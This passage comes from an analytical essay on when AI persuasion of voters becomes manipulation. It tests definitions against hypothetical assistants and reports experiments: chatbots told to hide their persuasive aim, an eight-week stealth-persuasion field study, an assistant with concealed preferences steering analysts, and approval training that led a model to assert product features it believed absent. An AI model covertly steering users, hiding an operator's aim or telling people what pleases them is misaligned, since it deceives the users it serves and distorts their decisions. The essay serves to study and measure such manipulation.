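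### The disclosure test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Alan Strudler's suggestion that it is enough for manipulation if an influence works "only because the person is unaware" of how it comes about. This suggests an experiment, which we can call the disclosure test:

1. Choose a fact that the system hides.
2. Tell it to a randomly chosen half of the users, and change nothing about the system.
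3. Compare how far the two groups' views move.

If the informed group moves much less, the influence probably depended on people not knowing the fact.

In several experiments, telling people that a message came from an AI made little difference to how much it persuaded them. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as importing medicines. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support moved by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups, although more than 90 percent of those who saw a label believed it. An AI label might even help the persuader. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive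 Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to the other side's position when they thought the message came from an AI.

Disclosing the aim is more promising. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to admit that it was trying to persuade anyone. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third group's card also disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim. The server running the chatbot didn't receive the group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't tailor its arguments to them.

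The AI label had no detectable effect, and the fuller notice halved the shift. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said they had been. People who saw the fuller notice looked harder for flaws in the arguments and thought worse of the campaign's methods, but they were not significantly angrier. The researchers had presented all the conversations as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so participants already had a good idea which side the chatbot was on, and the notice still made a large difference. Because it disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, we can't tell which mattered most.

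Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found a much smaller reduction in persuasion when they disclosed the aim of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. People's belief in their chosen theory fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points when they knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it might have missed a modest reduction, but its results make a halving of the effect unlikely.

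In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a vaguer warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively, but it didn't mention the particular chatbot people were about to use.

| Experiment | What people learned | Shift without this (points) | Shift with it (points) |
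|---|---|---|---|
| *PNAS Nexus* study | An AI wrote the message | Nearly 10 | Nearly 10 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Their conversation partner was an AI | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also its aim, its method and its secrecy | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their minds | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI systems in general may try to persuade | 8.4 | About 46% smaller |

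The difference in subject may explain why disclosure mattered so much less for conspiracy theories. Most policies have reasonable arguments on both sides, so someone who learns that a chatbot is promoting one side should suspect that it has left things out. If a chatbot shows that a photograph supposedly proving a conspiracy was taken ten years earlier, its motive matters less. The notices also differed, and only the British one revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

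### Failing the test and passing it

The part of a shift that disappears after disclosure may seem to be the manipulative part. On that view, if half of version E's 4-point effect disappeared when its users learned about the operator's instruction, we would discount 2 points.

Orchinik and Rand's results show why this could be unfair. Their general warning cut the chatbots' effect by nearly half, though it disclosed no hidden fact about them. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side their chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference. Much of the drop may therefore come from a general suspicion of AI. If the same warning also halved the effect of version A, a similar drop for E would be weak evidence that E was manipulative.

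An influence can also keep working after disclosure without being legitimate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants still moved by 6.3 points when they were given the fuller notice. The chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence, with a prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments that had made some persuasive models less accurate. Some participants may have moved because they believed false claims, since people can know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them without knowing which of its figures are wrong. Guilt can also persist after disclosure, just as the shopper can understand why the cheese is free and still feel obliged to buy. Passing the test shows only that the influence didn't depend much on hiding the disclosed fact.

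The test should also measure people's views on the issue, because their opinion of the persuader can change separately. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot through a virtual reality headset that could pass on their heart rate and pupil size. Before people knew the chatbot could get this data, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data, and after they found out, the difference was 0.33 points. But the chatbot with the data moved people's views further, and there was no clear evidence that this advantage shrank after disclosure. The study was small, and everyone learned about the sensors halfway through, so people may have rated the later conversations differently for other reasons, such as tiredness.

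### Secret persuasion can be weak or strong

People often assume that secret persuasion is especially powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to version E in a field experiment. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
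- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

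This doesn't mean openness made the persuasion stronger. The secret persuader had to wait for its topic to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade. To isolate concealment, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

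Secret persuasion could still be harmful despite this result. If every voter used an assistant that secretly promoted the same side, a 1-point shift could reverse a referendum that would otherwise have ended 50.5 to 49.5.

In other settings, an undisclosed preference can have a large effect. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI is imperceptibly manipulating our decisions") reports an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Fifty professional analysts used Anthropic's programming assistant to evaluate an advice scheme run by an imaginary farming co-operative. Four times, they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin toss decided which one the assistant favoured. The analysts didn't know about this preference. The assistant had instructions to argue for it persuasively without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence supported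 the other method.

The analysts agreed with these random preferences 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if the assistants had had no influence. Analysts who started with the opposite view switched in 60 percent of cases. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately made the preferences strong, and choosing a statistical method is not much like choosing how to vote. Still, this assistant and the one in the eight-week experiment both hid their aim, and their effects were very different. Whether people are asking for help with the very question on which the AI has a hidden preference probably matters more than whether the AI hides its aim.

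The experiment also suggests how to measure hidden influence. Afterwards, 52 percent of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, yet the AI had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it had led. Asking people whether an assistant influenced them is therefore unreliable. A better method is to randomise which way the assistant leans, measure how far people follow it, and compare the result with how much influence they report. A large gap would be evidence that the influence was hidden.

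If secrecy doesn't determine how well persuasion works, we need to judge secrecy separately from effectiveness. The two accounts imply that the secret persuader in the eight-week experiment was trying to manipulate people, even though it hardly changed their views. By the same accounts, the open conversation is less objectionable, although it changed people's views much more. Secrecy counts against the operator however small the effect, but the size of the effect also matters when we ask how far the public's views have been distorted.

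### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns used AI to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. One firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", chose to use the chatbots and said this was probably his campaign's most complicated decision.

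If a text names the campaign, voters know who is behind it and can guess the aim. Under the concealed-intent account, there is then little to object to, even if the chatbot argues hard. Voters may still not know that they are talking to an AI, since most states don't require campaigns to tell them. The label experiments suggest that knowing this would barely change how much the texts persuade them.

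People may have other reasons to care whether they are talking to a machine. A voter might tell someone she thinks is a volunteer about her husband's illness, without realising that the campaign can get a transcript. Had she known it was a machine, she might have told it nothing or never replied. If so, the campaign got her information by not telling her what she was talking to, whether or not it also won her vote.

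The disclosure test would need a small change here, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study required people to chat for at least two rounds, while a voter can ignore a text. A campaign could put the disclosure in half of its opening messages, then survey a sample of everyone it messaged, including those who never replied. A survey of only those who replied would miss any effect of the disclosure on who chose to talk.

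### The secret instruction in version E

These accounts explain Version E best. The assistant pretends simply to be helpful, which fits Bělohrad's definition, and the operator can deny the purpose of any single remark, as Whitfield's definition requires. Version E also fits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, unless the assistant would admit to the instruction when asked.

We can check that concealment is the problem by removing it. Suppose the assistant introduced every such remark with "The company that runs this service has asked me to promote this measure." Many users would find this irritating, and some would switch to another assistant. But the remarks would be much like magazine advertisements, and it is hard to see how they would manipulate anyone if the arguments were sound. Admitting that someone had asked the assistant to promote the measure, but not saying who, would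 be less satisfactory, because a voter might reasonably trust an argument less from a developer who would profit from the measure than from a hospital.

Now suppose another assistant had no such instruction and mentioned the measure, in exactly the same words, because it judged that this would help the user. Neither the users nor a fact-checker could tell the two assistants apart by reading a conversation. An investigator would need to see the operator's instructions, or at least compare the assistant with the same model running without them. Version E is a clear case under these accounts, but the company under suspicion holds most of the evidence.

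These accounts fit the other versions less well. Version A isn't manipulative as long as it really is trying to inform people. Version B conceals its intent if it poses as neutral while deliberately choosing facts that favor one side, and users can't easily notice what it leaves out. If it announces that it is making the case for the measure, it isn't manipulative on these accounts. Version C hides an intention to deceive if it lies deliberately, but not if it makes an honest mistake.

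Both accounts are too lenient towards version D. Users will almost always notice an attempt to make them feel guilty, and they can usually tell its purpose. Only the false urgency depends on hiding something, because users must not know the real deadline. Both accounts would find almost nothing manipulative in an assistant that openly tried to frighten and shame people into voting for the measure.

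The two accounts can classify Version F differently. Nobody intended its lean, so there is no concealed intent unless the system itself has intentions. Yet the lean may still be hidden influence, because users don't notice it and couldn't easily find it on their own. The case changes if the developer discovers the lean and says nothing, because the developer is then knowingly keeping it from voters, even though the replies are the same as before.

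## Indifference to reasons, and systems that have no clear intent

Version F leans towards the measure because its developer rewarded replies that users liked, though nobody intended the lean. Many definitions of manipulation are hard to apply here because they require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper behind Google DeepMind's experiment with the eight cues, still defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. In that experiment, the researchers supplied the purpose by giving the model a covert goal, but an investigator would find no such instruction in version F.

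She could look for the intention in the developer, but the developer may never have thought about the referendum. She could also treat F's 4 points as an accident, but that seems too lenient, because the training selected replies for a purpose. She could instead ask why the system came to use its means of influence.

### Choosing what works

Klenk defends an account of this kind. An influence is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

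1. It has a goal.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain why the influencer chose this way of reaching the goal.

Klenk calls this indifference. A fraudster who texts a parent while posing as a child in distress wants the money, and would use any other message that worked equally well. The first condition excludes pure accidents, such as when a very tall man intimidates people without trying to.

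The idea draws on earlier work. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", judging an argument by whether it moves the listener and not by whether it justifies anything. Marcia Baron holds that people can manipulate without intending to, if they intend to get something and are reckless about how they get it. On Baron's view, a canvasser who wants a pensioner's vote and doesn't care whether she gets it by explaining the budget or by making him feel guilty would be a manipulator, even if she thought of herself as honest.

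Mills and Baron were writing about people. Klenk adds that we can understand a goal as a function, so an automated system or even a simple tool can have one. The function of a "watch next video" button, for example, may be to keep people watching rather than to show them reasons.

Automated A/B testing shows how this works when nobody intends a trick. Suppose a campaign has two versions of a sign-up page. One explains the measure, and the other shows a countdown clock that restarts for every visitor. Software shows each page to half of the visitors, counts the sign-ups and keeps the clock page because it gets more. The campaign's staff may not know which page is running, so they haven't tried to deceive anyone, and there is no manipulation on an account that requires an intention to trick people. But both of Klenk's conditions hold, because the clock is on the page to get sign-ups and would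 be there whether or not it was accurate.

In a 2024 paper, Klenk treated chatbots optimised in this way as a future possibility. Hackenburg and colleagues have since optimised chatbots this way, using a reward model that selected replies by their predicted effect on the listener.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which predates the paper about Bob and the conspiracy theories, also deals with systems that manipulate without their designers intending it. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation could use and the problem with each, but doesn't settle on a definition.

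| Feature | Meaning | One way to look for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person would raise the system's reward in training | Trace what the reward depends on | Systems may ignore an incentive, or manipulate without one |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour affects an objective | Change what works and see whether the system adapts | No agreed measure |
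| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Ask people | People may be wrong about it |
| Harm | The person would have been better off otherwise | Compare with how they would have developed without the system | Someone has to judge which changes are bad |

Their definition of intent is functional. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition implies nothing about whether the system is conscious or has moral status, and it doesn't relieve the designers of responsibility.

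To test for such intent, they suggest using a definition from later work by Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could test version D on simulated voters, some of whom respond only to guilt and others only to statistics. If the assistant learns during each conversation which one works and switches to it, it is planning around its effect on the voter. If it keeps using guilt on voters who don't respond to it, it may just be repeating a pattern from its training text.

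The same test can give different answers for version F depending on whether it is applied to the finished assistant or to its training. The finished assistant might keep leaning towards the measure even with users who disliked the lean, so it would show no sign of intent. But if users had disliked the lean during training, the training would have removed it. Klenk's account can count this adaptation during training as selection for an effect, while an account based only on planning inside the assistant would leave it out.

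Carroll and colleagues explain why dropping intent from the definition altogether is also risky. During training, a system may try a reply at random that turns out to be covert, harmful and rewarded by the objective. A definition without intent would call that reply manipulation the first time it appeared, even though the system produced it by accident. Klenk's first condition can exclude this case, since the reply acquires a function only if training keeps it because of what it achieves.

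They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. The patient who took a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor seems to fit neither description. He knew about the pressure and wasn't convinced by it, but nobody forced him. The indifference account handles his case more easily, because what matters is whether the doctor showed her feelings to give him a reason to take the drug or simply because it would work, not whether he could see what she was doing.

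### Joining the criteria with "or"

An investigator who can't decide between the accounts might use them all, somewhat as Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition does. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the person's response must benefit the AI system, and the influence must involve bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or repercussions for the person. Klenk summarises these three alternatives as bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. The definition doesn't require intent.

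A definition like this catches guilt trips, lies and nagging, which no single criterion has managed. But it also inherits the mistakes of every criterion it includes. Suppose each of three criteria wrongly condemns 5 percent of legitimate influence, and their mistakes are independent. The share that at least one of them condemns is then

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

A story that plays on its readers' emotions, for example, could count as manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

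Klenk also objects on practical grounds that an operator who learns only that an assistant is "manipulative" doesn't know what to fix. A label identifying who is behind the assistant, for example, might address hidden influence but do nothing about the use of guilt. Investigators can avoid this problem by reporting which criterion the assistant failed. They could also treat the criteria as symptoms, none of which is enough alone to show manipulation. That would reduce the false positives, but someone would have to decide how many symptoms are enough.

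Investigators often can't tell from the words of a message alone whether it is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Adding more criteria doesn't help if they all apply to the text, because investigators need to know how the words were chosen.

### What the training rewards

For an AI system, part of that history is open to inspection, at least to the company that trained it. Carroll and colleagues recommend diagrams that trace how a system's actions affect its reward. The system has an incentive to change a person if one of the paths from its action to its reward runs through that person's state of mind. In version F there are at least two such paths:

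- reply → the user learns something useful → the user likes the reply → reward
- reply → the user feels agreed with → the user likes the reply → reward

Nearly any system that learns from people's ratings will have paths like these, so finding one proves little. How much of the reward comes through each path matters more. An investigator could write pairs of replies, one accurate but unwelcome and the other pleasing but empty, and see which the raters prefer. If they usually choose the pleasing reply, the training rewards pleasing people, whatever the developer intended.

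Experiments suggest that such objectives can make systems less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. In the elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. This kind of behaviour appeared even when the models were told to stay truthful. But simulated voters may be easier to fool than real ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies by their predicted effect on real people, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points.

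In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a reward closer to version F's. They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech made without regard for whether it is true. Klenk regards bullshit in this sense as a kind of manipulation. In the paper's main experiment, an assistant helped people shop, and the researchers controlled what it knew about the feature each shopper wanted. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for user satisfaction.

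| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training seems to have changed what the model said much more than what it "believed", which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They turned this comparison into an index. Write *p* for the probability that the model gives to a statement being true, and *y* for what it tells the user (1 for true, 0 for false). If *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements, the index is

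BI = 1 − |*r*|

A model might give four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the other two false, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it calls one likely and one unlikely statement true and the other two false, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

A consistent liar, who calls the last two true and the first two false, has an *r* of −1 and so also scores 0. That score is correct if the index measures indifference to truth, since a liar has to keep track of the truth. But a liar can still be indifferent to revealing reasons, which is the kind of indifference Klenk's account is about. An assistant that asserts only what it believes will also score near 0, even if it picks its facts one-sidedly. So although a high score is a bad sign, an assistant with a low score may still be manipulative.

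The shopping experiment used small models that are now old, and buying a television isn't much like voting. The researchers also looked at political prompts, where the most common fault was vague phrasing such as "many experts say". But human raters barely agreed on which replies contained such faults, so that finding deserves less weight.

Inspecting the reward can also miss manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can learn to manipulate by imitating its training text, without any reward for doing so.

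### What the assistant would have written

The other test needs no access to the training. Klenk suggests asking what the influencer would have done if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing this with what it did. For an AI system, we can actually produce the alternative:

1. Take a user's question and the assistant's reply.
2. Put the same question to a comparison system whose only task is to give the user what they need to decide.
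3. Repeat both steps several times, and compare what the replies include, emphasise and omit.
4. Give the two kinds of reply to randomly chosen groups of users, and compare how far their views move.

The last step, which goes beyond Klenk's proposal, measures how much of the shift in users depends on the difference between the assistant's replies and the informing ones. If users move 4 points after the assistant's replies and 3 points after the informing ones, that difference accounts for only 1 point.

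No experiment described so far has done all of this, but some come close. Google DeepMind's study compared two aims in the same model. The AI judge flagged far fewer manipulative cues when the model's task was to help a user decide than when it had a covert goal. However, the conversations in which the model helped a user decide were simulated, and the judge looked for only eight cues.

The Princeton researchers who studied ChatGPT's memory asked each question more than once per setting to subtract the ordinary variation between answers. In their repeat of the study, reported in CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), the difference that memory made still exceeded this variation by 0.16 standard deviations. Any comparison with an informing reply would also need to repeat each question and subtract the ordinary variation.

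The repeat also suggests that investigators would have to keep testing, because an assistant that passed in October might not have passed in November. Before the midterms, 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information. A week or so after the election, none did, and outright suggestions of a candidate had risen from 2 in 576 answers to 34 in 616. The later questions asked whom people should have voted for, which may explain some of the change.

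Choosing the comparison system is the hardest part. The same model without the operator's instruction would work for version E, but not for version F, because the lean is in the model and may remain even when the model is instructed to inform people. A better comparison for version F would be the model before it was trained on users' ratings, which is how Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of that training. Investigators could also have the two campaigns agree on an answer to compare against. But the campaigns could easily disagree about what revealing reasons involves, which Klenk admits the account needs to describe more fully.

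### Does every language model manipulate?

Klenk acknowledges that this account risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative. A language model first learns to predict text, then to produce replies that people rate highly. Neither process is meant to reveal reasons. If that makes every reply indifferent to reasons, version A counts as manipulative along with the rest, and the account can't help us tell persuasion from manipulation.

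A model that has learned only to predict text has no goal of influencing anyone, so it doesn't meet the first condition. This doesn't help much with the assistants that voters use, because they have been further trained on people's reactions.

A better answer is that revealing reasons can be part of the explanation for a reply even if it was never a stated goal of training. If raters check the facts and reward clear explanations, the assistant explains things clearly because doing so shows people reasons. The human brain didn't evolve for the purpose of revealing reasons either, but that doesn't mean every teacher manipulates her pupils. We judge a teacher by why she chose a particular lesson. Similarly, we can ask why an assistant gives a particular reply, and the answer may be different for a table of costs than for a compliment.

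The account also seems to classify anyone determined to win as manipulative. A barrister picks the arguments that will work on the jury, and would pick others if those worked better. But the rules of the court forbid her to lie, so effectiveness alone doesn't explain her choice. A chatbot arguing for an assigned candidate could be in a similar position if it had firm limits. Evaluators can test this by setting up conversations in which a weak argument or a false figure would persuade the simulated voter better than a sound argument. A chatbot that keeps to the sound argument and loses the vote is not indifferent to reasons in the relevant sense, whereas one that switches was honest earlier only because honesty worked.

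### When a chatbot recommends the wrong party

Voting advice is a hard case because chatbots have given badly skewed advice even though nobody seems to have wanted the skew. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat using 200 voter profiles for each party in parliament (Euronews, 2025). It built the profiles from the statements in two established voting-advice tools and asked each chatbot for its top three parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026).

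Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in the chatbots' advice in over 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot. If each of 15 parties had the same number of matching profiles, a perfect adviser would have put one of those two first in about 13 percent of cases. Some parties almost never came first, even when the profile matched their views exactly. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which left-wing profiles go to GroenLinks-PvdA, right-wing profiles go to the PVV, and the centre almost disappears.

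The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungary in March 2026, about two weeks before it published its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers gave each voter profile to each chatbot ten times and asked whom to vote for. The table shows how often the chatbots identified the correct party as the best match.

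| Chatbot | Profile matching Tisza (opposition) | Profile matching Fidesz (government) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. Polls consistently showed that this small party had no significant chance of entering parliament, so a voter who followed that advice would probably have wasted her vote. With ten tests in each cell, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two profiles is too large to attribute to chance. Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, and that the study doesn't claim the chatbots affected the result.

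The evidence suggests that the bias was unintentional. International IDEA reports that the Dutch authority considered the chatbots clearly but "not deliberately" biased, and the Hungarian researchers found no sign of deliberate engineering. The pattern also looks more like missing information than favouritism. The Dutch chatbots leaned towards a party on each side, and the Hungarian ones overlooked a party that had risen quickly since 2024. In a later Dutch test on municipal elections, chatbots usually left out local parties, which the authority attributed partly to the greater visibility of national parties in the training data, according to NL Times. Parties that have been written about extensively over the years seem to do well whatever they stand for.

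This explanation is still a guess about any particular answer. The Dutch authority says it is impossible to find out why a voter got a given piece of advice, because the systems aren't transparent. But researchers could test the explanation in general by pasting every party's programme into the conversation before asking for advice. If the skew disappeared, missing information would be the probable cause.

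If the skew is an error, it fails Klenk's first condition, because it wasn't kept for its effect on votes. The way the chatbots presented their advice is more suspicious. They often said they couldn't tell people how to vote, or couldn't calculate an exact match, and then ranked the parties anyway. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT once gave the Socialist party MSZP a match of 25–35 percent and another time 60–70 percent. A figure that changes this much between identical questions gives the voter no reason to choose any party, but it does satisfy a user who asked for one. Nobody has shown that training for approval produced this false precision. If it did, as it produced the shopping assistant's confident claims, then the false precision meets both of Klenk's conditions, with the user's satisfaction as the goal.

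An error can also become reckless once people know about it. ChatGPT and Gemini were both in the Dutch test, whose results came out in October 2025, and were still guiding Hungarian voters five months later. The Dutch authority says that companies had promised measures against voting advice, but that these often don't work. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, draws a similar distinction in *An Export We Don't Want*. It found that AI models reflected the speech restrictions of repressive governments, and said that "inadequate due diligence" could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. On Baron's view, a company that wants satisfied users but doesn't care how its product satisfies them could be manipulating voters without any political aim, although developers and operators may share the blame.

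Errors can also harm an election. Before the 2026 midterms, NPR saw Claude give registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. No one would call that manipulation, but a citizen who believed it could lose her vote. Errors therefore matter when judging whether a result reflects what the public wants, but a criterion for manipulation doesn't cover them.

### The lean in version F

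Version D is an easy case for the indifference account. The assistant uses guilt and false urgency because they work, and this is manipulative even though users can see what it is doing, which was a problem for the accounts based on hiding. Version E also counts as manipulative. Its arguments are sound, but an assistant trying to inform people wouldn't bring up a referendum in a conversation about soup. It would still count as manipulative with a disclosure, so the account is stricter about open advertising than most people are. Klenk can reply that manipulation is only wrong to some degree, and that in some advertising the degree is small.

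Version B is manipulative if the assistant leaves out the other side's facts because they would reduce support for the measure. If the user asked for the best case for the measure, the same selection gives her the reasons she wanted. Version C is manipulative if the assistant makes false claims because they persuade, but if it mistakenly relied on an out-of-date budget, it tried to reveal reasons and failed. Version A is not manipulative, even if its developer keeps it balanced only to retain customers. Customers stay because the answers inform them, so revealing reasons is still part of why the assistant gives balanced answers.

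How to judge version F depends on why users liked the replies that favoured the measure. There are at least three possible reasons, and any of them could produce the same text.

The first possible explanation is that most of the people whose ratings trained the assistant already supported the measure, and the lean survived training because they liked being told they were right. Both of Klenk's conditions hold, but the goal was approval, and the 4-point effect on undecided voters was a side effect. If this explanation is right, retraining a copy on ratings from the measure's opponents should reverse the lean.

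Users may also have become happier with the assistant after it won them over, as Bob did after his conversion. Training would then have rewarded the change of mind itself. This would be the worst version of F, because changing voters' minds would have been part of the replies' purpose, even though nobody had decided that it should be. Retraining on opponents' ratings might not remove the lean in this case, because opponents who were won over would start giving high ratings too.

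Finally, the evidence may favour the measure, and users may have liked the replies because they explained that evidence well. In that case F is close to version A, and its lean is no more objectionable than a doctor's lean towards vaccines.

An investigator with access to the training could try to separate these. Without that access, she could still run the comparison with informing replies, using a baseline that didn't come from the same ratings. If the baseline's users also moved 4 points, she would have no reason to discount F's effect. If they moved only 1 point, the other 3 would depend on something that F's training had added to the reasons. She could therefore work out how much of the shift to question without knowing whether anyone, or anything, had intended it.

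## Whether voters would accept the influence on reflection

An investigator who compares an assistant's replies with informing ones has to decide what an informing reply would contain. The political theorist James Fishkin defines manipulation in a way that leaves more of this decision to voters. As Noggle quotes the definition, a message manipulates someone if its sender means it to change her views "in a way she would not accept" if she thought about it under good conditions, which include having good information and the relevant arguments.

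This test allows for voters learning from the influence, unlike Goodin's, which depends on what a voter would have chosen without it. A voter who learns the measure's true cost from an assistant would probably be glad, on reflection, to know it.

It isn't clear whether the voter has to accept only the view she ended up with or also how the assistant got her there. Suppose version C lies to her about the cost, and she later learns the truth but still supports the measure. She accepts the change but may well resent the lie. Fishkin's method for finding out what people think under good conditions only measures whether they accept the change, so an investigator would have to ask about the lie separately.

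### Deliberative polling

The method is called Deliberative Polling. Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, describes the usual steps:

1. Survey a random sample of the public.
2. Invite them to a weekend of discussion, and give them balanced briefing materials.
3. Assign them at random to small groups, with trained moderators who stop anyone from dominating.
4. Let them put the groups' questions to competing experts and politicians.
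5. Give them the same confidential survey again.

Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, adds that committees representing different views should supervise the materials. The result is a "hypothetical inference" about what the whole population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth.

A 2003 American poll on foreign policy shows how deliberation can correct a distortion. At the start, participants thought the government should cut or abolish foreign aid, and only 18 percent knew that aid made up 1 percent or less of the federal budget. By the end, 64 percent knew this and a majority wanted more aid. Under Fishkin's definition, a campaign that used the misunderstanding to win support for cuts would be manipulating voters.

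But a change of mind during deliberation doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the participants beforehand. In October 1999, during a Deliberative Poll on whether Australia should become a republic, participants' support rose from 57 to 73 percent. In the referendum a few weeks later, about 55 percent voted no. People who have studied a question for a weekend will often disagree with people who haven't, whatever the campaigns did. Fishkin estimates that between half and two-thirds of policy attitudes change significantly in these polls. An investigator who had an assistant's users deliberate, and attributed every change of mind to manipulation by the assistant, would find almost any assistant manipulative.

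### Comparing users with non-users

To isolate the assistant's influence, she needs four groups. Suppose she recruits people before the campaign, decides at random who will use the assistant, and then decides at random who in each group will deliberate. Among people who don't deliberate, average support ends up at 48 for non-users and 52 for users, as in the referendum example. The people who do deliberate could produce several patterns:

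| Pattern | Non-users after deliberating | Users after deliberating | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 48 | 48 | Users gave up the shift once they had thought about it |
| Endorsed | 52 | 52 | The assistant moved users to where deliberation takes people anyway |
| Reversed | 44 | 44 | The assistant moved users away from the view they reach on reflection |
| Unresolved | 48 | 52 | The shift lasted, but deliberation didn't lead anyone else to it |

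She has to look at both averages. If she followed only the users, she would see no change in either the endorsed or the unresolved pattern, and might call both a success for the assistant. She also can't rely only on the gap between the two deliberating groups, because the first three patterns all show no gap but mean very different things.

An innocent explanation for the unresolved pattern is that the assistant gave users a good argument that the briefing materials left out. It may instead have changed them in a way that a weekend of discussion couldn't undo, which would be worrying. She could test the innocent explanation by adding the assistant's best arguments to the materials and repeating the deliberation with new people. If the new non-users also moved to 52, the arguments were probably responsible.

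The groups that don't deliberate are necessary because influence fades even without deliberation. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, most of the initial shift had disappeared a little over a month later. If users' support drifted from 52 to 50 before the discussion weekend, deliberation could not have caused that 2-point drop.

Deliberation may also bring people closer together regardless of what divided them. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, discusses evidence that it can reduce polarisation. A gap between users and non-users might therefore shrink for that reason rather than because users had seen through the assistant. A comparison group of people whom a newspaper had moved by 4 points would help. If deliberation undid as much of the newspaper's effect as of the assistant's, it would be unfair to discount only the assistant's.

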